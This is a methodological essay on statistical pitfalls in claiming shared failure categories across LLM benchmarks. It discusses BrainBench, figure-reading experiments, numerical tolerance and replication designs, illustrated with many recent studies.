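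### Three universal failures in BrainBench

Tang's BrainBench has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories of five. The categories are narrow and Tang defined them in advance, which avoids some of the problems above, but five questions are very few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for an individual BrainBench category.

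If the three questions that all eight models always failed were a random three of the 100, at least two would be in the same category about 12% of the time. The result would be convincing only if all three were in one category, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times.

Tang doesn't list the categories of all three questions, but the published scores show that they can't all be in the same category. Each category has five questions, so a model that always fails one can score at most 80% on the category, and a model that always fails two can score at most 60%. In 12 of the 20 categories, at least one model scored above 80%, so those categories contain no universal failures. In seven of the other eight, the best score was between 67% and 80%, so each can contain at most one. Only "semantic scope trick", which includes misreading "exactly" as "at least", could contain two.

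The category of self-defeating actions contains one of the three questions, and by the same reasoning it can't contain another. The category's average score was 72.5%, so the models averaged about 91% on the other four. They generally handle self-defeating actions well but fail one particular question about them.

The category averages are also imprecise. Because this category contains one question that every model failed and at least one that every model solved, the standard error of its average is at least 18 points. With only five questions, the 95% interval extends about 50 points in either direction, so the category's average isn't reliably different from those of the two hardest categories, which were both 40%.

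Some of Tang's other findings have the same weakness. Extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on "naive physics" by 26.7 points, and Tang calls results like this an "overthinking paradox". With five questions and three runs, 26.7 points is four answers out of 15. Tang also made 40 such comparisons, one per category for each of two models, so a few sizeable drops could easily have occurred by chance.

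Tang's results support only part of the phrase "reasoning blind spots shared across architectures." The models on this panel do share the failures, but the eight rows represent only six models from two companies, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each appear with and without extended thinking. Tang presents no evidence about how the models' architectures differ. Calling the failures *reasoning* failures assumes that the questions are sound and easy for people, but Tang did not test people, and a language model graded the answers. "Blind spot" suggests a kind of question, but the results identify three individual questions, at least two of them in different categories.

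Other evidence supports a weaker claim about one of BrainBench's hardest categories, in which models overlook a physical requirement such as bringing the car to the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from eight developers on 1,145 new questions with related traps. For example, a user might ask for help refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station and include distracting details about distances and prices. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 avoided it less than 30% of the time.

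This suggests that many models share a tendency, but not one that makes them fail every time. The percentages also differ from what they would be on ordinary questions because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had answered too easily. They state that the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are. They also kept the five best versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 questions probably represent about 229 separate scenarios.

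### Using the pass rate of every item

A test on universal failures discards most of the data, because it treats a question that the models solved in one of 12 attempts the same as one they always solved. A researcher can instead calculate each question's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, and check which features are associated with low rates.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, did this with 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. The researchers tested 27 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with the clues in all six possible orders. Only four puzzles were never solved, far too few to sort into categories, but all 200 had a pass rate.

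The researchers correlated the pass rates with eight features of the puzzles, one at a time. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and assumes only that the relationship runs consistently in one direction.

| Feature | Correlation with models' pass rate | Correlation with people's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| How common the answer is in Dutch news | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Number of meanings listed on Wikipedia | 0.38 | 0.25 |
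| Views of the Wikipedia pages | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Average length of the clues | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Number of clues that contain a name | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The first three correlations with the models' pass rates remain significant after correction for eight tests, but two weaker ones do not. For the six proprietary configurations alone, answer length had a correlation of −0.17, and its p-value rose from 0.014 to 0.11 after correction. People also found familiar words easier, so these results mostly reflect ordinary difficulty rather than a weakness specific to models.

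Common words tend to have more meanings and more page views, so separate correlations can't show which of the two matters. A regression that includes all the features together would be better. The average pass rate also gives most weight to weaker models, since 21 of the 27 configurations were open-weight models that scored below 40%. To draw conclusions about universal failures, the researcher has to assume that the features that make puzzles harder on average also make them impossible for the whole panel.

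A *multilevel model* can separate several influences at once. For right-or-wrong answers, a suitable version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + β × (1 if the item needs a figure) + effects of subject and other demands + effect of the group + effect of the item

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The coefficient β measures how much harder figure items are once the other influences are taken into account. The last two terms are *random effects*. They let groups and individual items be unusually easy or hard for reasons that the labels don't capture. Mandujano Reyes uses a simpler model with the same two random effects to compare AI models.

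The item effect is essential because without it, every trial by every AI model would count as new evidence about figures, and β would look far more certain than it is. The software can also drop a random effect without making this obvious. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, it estimated both sources of variation as zero even though the data contained groups.

Multilevel models assume that the items are a reasonable sample of the kind the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, that trials of the same item are independent once the listed influences are accounted for, and usually that the random effects follow a bell curve. The formula above also assumes that figures make items harder by the same amount for every AI model. Letting β differ between AI models is a useful check, because a low average could come from two that can't read figures at all and two that read them well. If the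 weakness is shared, β should be clearly negative for every AI model.

### Repeating the test on new items

The best protection against a category that arose by chance is to form it on one set of items and test it on another. The researcher writes down the definition, the panel, the number of trials and the statistical test, then collects new items and labels them before any model answers them. Choosing the new items because a model failed them would invalidate the test. If the researcher tests only one category on the new items, the result needs no correction for the categories considered earlier.

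In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) split benchmarks so that they can find a model's weaknesses on some questions and check them on separate ones. Their method arranges questions in a tree of increasingly specific skills and looks for branches where the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. They acknowledge that they run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, but accuracy on the separate questions was generally below the threshold in the branches identified as weak. They also found weaknesses on one mathematics benchmark and checked them on another.

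Testing new models on the old items is not a substitute for testing on new items. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, grouped tasks from six benchmarks by which models had failed them, and predicted how a model left out of the grouping would do on each group. This shows that another model tends to fail the same tasks, but not that it would fail new tasks of the same kind. Saban also had GPT-5.4 write 1,203 new tasks aimed at the groups, which could be used to test whether it would. In a separate set of conversations, Saban found a group of ten tasks that DeepSeek always passed and four GPT and Claude models nearly always failed. Saban sensibly calls this a hypothesis that needs a larger test.

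The number of new items needed depends on the size of the real difference. In the example, 25% of figure items (5 of 20) and about 4% of the others (3 of 80) were universal failures. The table shows roughly how many new items of *each* kind would give an 80% chance of a significant result with a one-sided Fisher's test at the 0.05 level, assuming the items are independent.

| Universal failures among figure items | Universal failures among other items | New items needed of each kind |
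|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | about 40 |
| 15% | 5% | about 130 |
| 10% | 5% | about 380 |

The first row is probably too optimistic. The researcher noticed the figure category because its difference was unusually large in the first set, and part of that difference was probably luck. Planning for 15% against 5% is safer, but it requires about 260 new items, more than twice the size of the original benchmark. If each figure has five questions with a correlation of 0.3 among them, the design effect is 2.2, and the test would need about 290 figure items instead of 130.

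Comparing average pass rates can reduce the number of items the test needs. If pass rates vary between items with a standard deviation of 35 points, about 38 items with figures and 38 without are enough to detect a 20-point difference in the average. This tests the weaker claim that figures make items harder for the panel, not that they cause universal failures, but a small team has the resources to do it.

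New items are best taken from a different source, because a fault in the original benchmark may recur in new items from the same place. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about sensitive subjects in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. More requests and votes from the same site would probably have reproduced the low ranking, even though it reflected voters' preferences more than a lack of ability.

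## Changing the questions to confirm a category: figures and numbers

Even if models also fail new questions in a category, the category is only a hypothesis about why they fail. Models might fail questions with figures more often because those questions are longer or ask for more precise answers. To test whether the figure itself is the obstacle, the researcher can write a second version of each question that differs only in the figure and compare the models' results on the two versions.

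A paired version of the earlier question about bacterial growth drops the graph and states that there were 2,000 cells at hour 1 and 50,000 at hour 5. The calculation and the correct answer stay the same. If models that always failed the original solve this version, their trouble was getting the two numbers from the graph. If they still fail, they have some other problem and may also have trouble with the graph.

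### Controls

Some of the original failures may have been bad luck, so the original question has to be tested again alongside the changed version, with the same number of trials. A model that solves a question one time in five has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three new trials, even if the change did nothing. Without retesting the original, that success could look like an effect of the change.

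Similar questions that the models already solve should get the same change. If models start to fail these questions once a description replaces the figure, the description probably leaves something out. Including questions that the models solve only some of the time also shows whether the change makes every question easier.

The number of questions still limits the conclusion. If the change made no difference, the score on each question would be as likely to fall as to rise, leaving ties aside. With five questions, all five would improve by chance about 3% of the time, and at least four would improve about 19% of the time. With three questions, all three would improve by chance 12.5% of the time.

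*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) started with simple questions about video and sound that all nine of its models had answered correctly, and combined the facts into questions with two or three steps. Average accuracy was 64.1% on the two-step questions and 62.3% on the three-step questions. The models had already answered correctly about each fact separately, so most of the new failures probably came from combining them.

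The same idea applies to the earlier example, in which models failed questions needing both a figure and a precise number five times as often as questions needing only one. The researcher can write four versions of a question, pairing a graph or a table with easy or awkward numbers. If models fail only the version with a graph and awkward numbers, the combination causes the failures.

### Four versions of a figure question

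A question with a figure can appear with the figure, without it, with an exact description in words, or with the underlying data, such as a table of cell counts for every hour. For a question that every model failed in its original form, the results point to different explanations:

| Without the figure | With a description | With the data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Solve | Solve | The models can't get the information from the figure |
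| Fail | Fail | Solve | The description is incomplete, or the models can't turn it into numbers |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The reasoning or calculation is at fault, or the answer key is wrong |
| Solve | Solve | Solve | The text was enough, and the figure misled the models |

The description has to give only what the figure shows. It can include "the count rises from 2,000 to 50,000" but not "the count rises 25-fold", because that gives the model part of the calculation.

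Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, ran most of these versions on physics and geometry problems with five models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash. People wrote the exact descriptions. Two sets of geometry problems gave very different results:

| Average accuracy | Question only | With the figure | With an exact description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K (school geometry) | 13.1% | 46.9% | 73.2% |
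| OlympiadBench (competition geometry) | 28.9% | 32.1% | 32.4% |

On the school problems, the models needed the figure and lost about 26 points because they read it badly. On the competition problems, an exact description helped no more than the figure did, so most of the difficulty was probably in the geometry. Putting both sets into one category called "geometry with figures" would hide this difference.

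The cause of failure can also differ between models. Given an exact description of the diagram, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had missed with the diagram, while Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of those it had missed. Two models can therefore fail figure questions at similar rates without sharing a weakness in reading figures.

Jaiswal and colleagues also report that adding a diagram can hurt performance. On one physics benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL 72B failed 46.1% of the problems it had solved from the text alone when the diagram was added. The diagram probably caused fewer failures than that, because the model would have failed some of these problems on a second attempt at the text version too. Running the text version again would measure how many.

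Another check is to ask the model to transcribe the figure. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) gave models puzzles drawn as diagrams, had them transcribe each diagram, and also gave them the same puzzles as exact text. Across models, 68% of the wrong answers to the diagrams came with a perfect transcription. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort gave 144 wrong answers, of which 115 came with a perfect transcription. It also got the other 29 puzzles wrong when it had the exact text. Although all 144 errors involved a figure, none is evidence that the model couldn't see it.

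A model may also read a figure correctly and reason well from text, yet do worse when it has to reason from the image. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) tested this with competition mathematics problems shown as text, as a picture of the text, and as text that the model itself had extracted from the picture. All the models did worse with the picture than with the original text. If a model succeeds with its own extracted text but fails with the picture, the difference can't come from being given a better description of the problem, because the model wrote that text itself. The loss seems to be smaller in models trained to reason at length. *TokenSwap* (2026) found that replacing parts of a text with images lowered reasoning models' scores by about 10 points on average, while other models typically lost more than 15.

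### Taking the figure away

In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan tested six models on 376 middle-school mathematics questions whose figures contain information that the text does not. Each model attempted every question three times with the figure and three times without it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and three were reasoning models.

| Model | Correct with figure | Refused with figure | Correct without figure | Refused without figure |
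|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.6% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 96.1% |
| o3 | 53.6% | 19.1% | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.7% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4 | 40.6% | 31.6% | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 13.3% | 0.9% | 96.8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 34.5% | 6.7% | 1.6% | 95.4% |

For 362 of the 376 questions, no model ever found the answer without the figure, which confirms that nearly all of them need it. Human reviewers also rechecked twenty questions that a model had solved without the figure and found six that had been wrongly labeled as needing it, including one that gave a circle's diameter and asked for its radius.

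For 113 questions, no model was right in at least two of its three attempts with the figure. This count may include questions that a model solved once. At most 105 questions were universal failures, because the best model, o4-mini, failed 120 in all three attempts, and at least one of the non-reasoning models solved 15 of those. Some of these failures may be refusals, since the study counts a refusal as a failure and Grok 4 refused nearly a third of the time even with the figure.

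To find out what went wrong, Croteau and Heffernan read answers to the 83 questions that at least one model in one of the two groups solved but every model in the other always failed. In 58 of 68 failed answers, non-reasoning models misread the figure. One question showed a phone's battery falling from 100% at hour 2 to 40% at hour 4, a rate of 30% an hour. GPT-4o measured from hour 1 and answered 20%.

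Reasoning models also misread the figure in their working for 15 of their 68 correct answers to the same questions. Each of the 83 questions was solved by at least one model, so none was a universal failure. Removing the figure proves that it is necessary, but not that the models misread it. The test therefore can't show that misreading also explains many of the questions that all six models failed, though that is a reasonable guess. Showing this would require exact descriptions of the figures, which the researchers leave to future work. They have released 61 questions that all six models solved every time, which would serve as good controls.

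### Letting the models use code

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) kept the images the same and changed the tools. Their benchmark has five questions for each of 17 tasks, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the shapes that match a template. The images look like photographs, and a person has to keep looking back at them to find the answer. Three people averaged 96.1%, so the questions are answerable. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 questions.

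The six models gave only 30 correct answers between them, so all six must have failed at least 55 of the 85 questions, with one attempt each. More thinking barely helped. GPT-5.5 solved 2 questions with its reasoning off and 9 at the highest setting. Three models then tried again as coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs:

| Model | All 85 questions, no tools | All 85, with code | 25 path-following questions, no tools | 25 path-following, with code |
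|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 10 |

Code helped most with comparing details in different parts of an image, where the agents solved between 43% and 66% of the questions. A program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits each candidate. Code helped much less with following paths, and no agent solved any of the questions about counting tangled loops, though there were only five.

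The agents' programs often failed on realistic textures, and the agents didn't notice. For one image of a network on cobblestones, a program found 56 of the 68 junctions and 67 of the 77 connecting strands. The agent used the correct formula for the number of enclosed regions but got 67 − 56 + 1 = 12 instead of 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. In a maze, another program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor. Zhang and colleagues argue that a glance at the agent's own marked-up image would have exposed such mistakes, but the agents couldn't see well enough to check.

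The experiment suggests that "questions with complicated images" is too broad a category, because the same change affects the tasks in it very differently. The experiment doesn't show whether models fail at seeing or at calculating, since code can do both. This can be tested directly, because a program generated the exact geometry behind every image. If a model can count the loops from a list of coordinates but not from the image, its problem is seeing them.

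### Which figure weaknesses are current

Results like these go out of date quickly. The best model in *VisOnlyQA* (2024) scored 54.2% on questions that only required reading a scientific figure, while people scored 93.5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 92.8% on documents and charts in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), above the human score of 89.3%. It still scored below people at telling very similar things apart, with 86.1% against 96.5%.

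Much of the improvement came in one model generation. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows come from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human-like visual perception, and the last two come from OpenAI.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
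| Locating items on a screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Transcribing string quartet scores (maximum 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |

A panel of models from the summer of 2026 could have produced a convincing category of chart-reading failures, but most of those failures might disappear if GPT-6 Astra were added to the panel. Zhang and colleagues also tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, so their results on tracing paths may be out of date. Counting is more likely to be a current weakness. Miscounting was also common among the visual errors that made up 73% of the failures in Google's November benchmark.

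Even "counting" is too broad a category. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on counting in the table above but 62.4% on the counting questions of another benchmark, PerceptionBench, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). In the same source, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Seed 2.1 Pro at counting (62.4% against 51.2%) but worse at reading text in images (54.9% against 66.7%). A researcher who reports a weakness in "figures" should therefore name the operation and the models that fail at it.

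### Five ways to get a number wrong

Some causes of failure are specific to numerical questions. Suppose a hospital has a sample of iodine-131 with an activity of 200 megabecquerels (MBq, a unit of radioactivity) and a half-life of 8.02 days, and the question asks for the activity after 30 days. Thirty days is 30/8.02 = 3.741 half-lives, so the answer is 200 × 2^(−3.741), or 14.96 MBq.

| What happened | Answer (MBq) | Error | At 5% tolerance | At 1% tolerance |
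|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong method: used e^(−30/8.02) | 4.75 | −68% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Arithmetic slip: wrote 30/8.02 = 3.47 | 18.05 | +21% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Misread value: took the half-life as 8.20 | 15.84 | +5.9% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Early rounding: used 3.7 half-lives | 15.39 | +2.9% | Right | Wrong |
| Strict grader: rejected a correct answer with fewer digits | 15.0 | +0.3% | Right | Right |

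If every model on a panel rounds to 3.7 half-lives, the question is a universal failure at 1% tolerance but not at 5%. An answer within 1% of the correct value would count as wrong only if the grader required an exact match. Re-marking the stored answers at several tolerances shows how many of the universal failures depend on the marking rule, and it requires no new trials.

A loose tolerance can also hide mistakes. A model that misreads the half-life as 8 days gets 14.87, which is 0.6% too low but still passes with a 1% tolerance. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists rounding that hides an error as one way wrong working can lead to a right answer.

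The tolerance for each question should depend on how precisely a person can read its figure. If a careful person can read the bacterial growth curve only to within 5%, a 5% error in one of the two readings changes the calculated growth rate by 1.5%. A 1% tolerance would mark some careful readers wrong.

Model graders can be too strict even when no rule requires it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), they rejected correct answers that differed from the textbook's only by normal rounding, including an exact answer of 9.361 yards. When given the correct solution, the graders accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected 12 correct ones, up from 9.

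### When most errors are small

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations in October 2025. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the answer key. An answer counted as right only if it matched every digit the calculator displayed. Accuracy ranged from 45.2% to 63%. Rounding or precision accounted for 34.7% of the errors, calculation mistakes for 33.4%, a wrong method or formula for 13.4% and a wrong assumption for 11.8%.

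One question asked for the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The answer key gave $53,892.27, and three models answered $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45, all within 0.04% of the key. Exact marking makes sense for a bank balance, but average accuracy would have risen from about 54% to about 70% if every rounding or precision error had counted as correct.

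Finding the first wrong value in the working helps to sort numerical errors. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, counted an error as a sign error only if that value had the right size and the wrong sign. If the size was also wrong, it counted the error as an arithmetic error.

The researcher should then correct that value and redo the rest of the calculation, because the first mistake may not have caused most of the error. In an ORCA question about retirement savings, Herambourg and colleagues attribute Grok 4's wrong answer to a slip in one term, which it calculated as $348,659 instead of $348,610.83. Correcting that term would change the total by only about $48, but the total was $46,292 too high. Nearly all the error must have come from the interest on monthly deposits, the other part of the calculation, where the model may have made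 a different assumption about compounding.

### Testing the cause of a numerical failure

Several changed versions of the iodine question can separate these causes:

- *Ask for the formula alone.* A model that gives 200 × 2^(−30/8.02) knows the method. One that gives 200 × e^(−30/8.02) would still fail with a perfect calculator.
- *Allow a calculator or code.* If the failures stop, the models could set up the problem but not carry out the arithmetic.
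- *Use easy values.* With a half-life of 8 days and a wait of 32 days, exactly four half-lives pass and the answer is 12.5. A model that solves this version but not the original probably has trouble with the awkward numbers.
- *Use new awkward values.* If the failures continue, the problem isn't specific to the original numbers.
- *Ask for full precision until the last step.* If this cures the failure, early rounding was the cause.

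The calculator test needs a version in which the models cannot use any tools. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, notes that commercial models often use tools for large calculations. Chat products may do this without the researcher asking, in which case the models would have a calculator in both versions of the test.

The same paper reports that commercial models have improved at arithmetic but still make mistakes, although its experiments used small models. There is less evidence about how the strongest current models handle numbers than about how they handle figures. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so a general inability to produce exact numbers is implausible. A narrower weakness, such as long arithmetic without tools, would need a separate test.

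### Two genetics questions and a claim about cognition

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* draws a much broader conclusion from wrong answers. The five models each answered 100 questions once in English and once in Turkish, and got 977 of 1,000 answers right. The 23 errors were on 12 questions. The paper finds that they cluster in multistep Bayesian reasoning and evolving scientific knowledge, and concludes that this "reveals interpretable cognitive boundaries".

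The Bayesian boundary is based on a single question, about the chance that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The evolving-knowledge boundary is also based on a single question, the earlier one about the smallest human chromosome. Each question had five wrong answers out of ten, so neither was a universal failure. The paper's counts also imply that at most four of the five models got either question wrong. The remaining 13 errors, more than half of the total, were spread across ten other questions.

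All five wrong answers to the Bayesian question were the same option, as with the chromosome question. But one question can't show that models struggle with Bayesian reasoning in general, because the wording, the options or a single tempting shortcut might have caused the errors. The paper calls its analysis of shared errors exploratory and "hypothesis-generating", which is a better description than "cognitive boundaries".

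Changed versions could test both claims. In the Bayesian question, the woman has a 1/2 chance of being a carrier before anyone considers her three unaffected sons. A carrier would have three unaffected sons 1/8 of the time, so her chance of being a carrier is

(1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2) = 1/9

With one, two or four unaffected sons, the answer becomes 1/3, 1/5 or 1/17. Leaving out the division by the total would give 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32, and ignoring the sons would always give 1/2. If several models consistently gave the answers that one of these errors produces, and did the same on questions about other diseases, that would be good evidence of a shared mistake in Bayesian reasoning. If they solved the new versions, the problem would be specific to the original question.

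For the chromosome question, the simplest change is to ask which human chromosome has the fewest base pairs. Chromosome 21 has less DNA than chromosome 22, which is traditionally taught as the smallest. If a model answers 21 to the new wording, it can produce the current fact, and its earlier answer of 22 probably reflected the traditional sense of "smallest". If it still answers 22, its information may be outdated, but a claim about evolving knowledge in general would require testing many more facts that have changed, along with similar facts that haven't.
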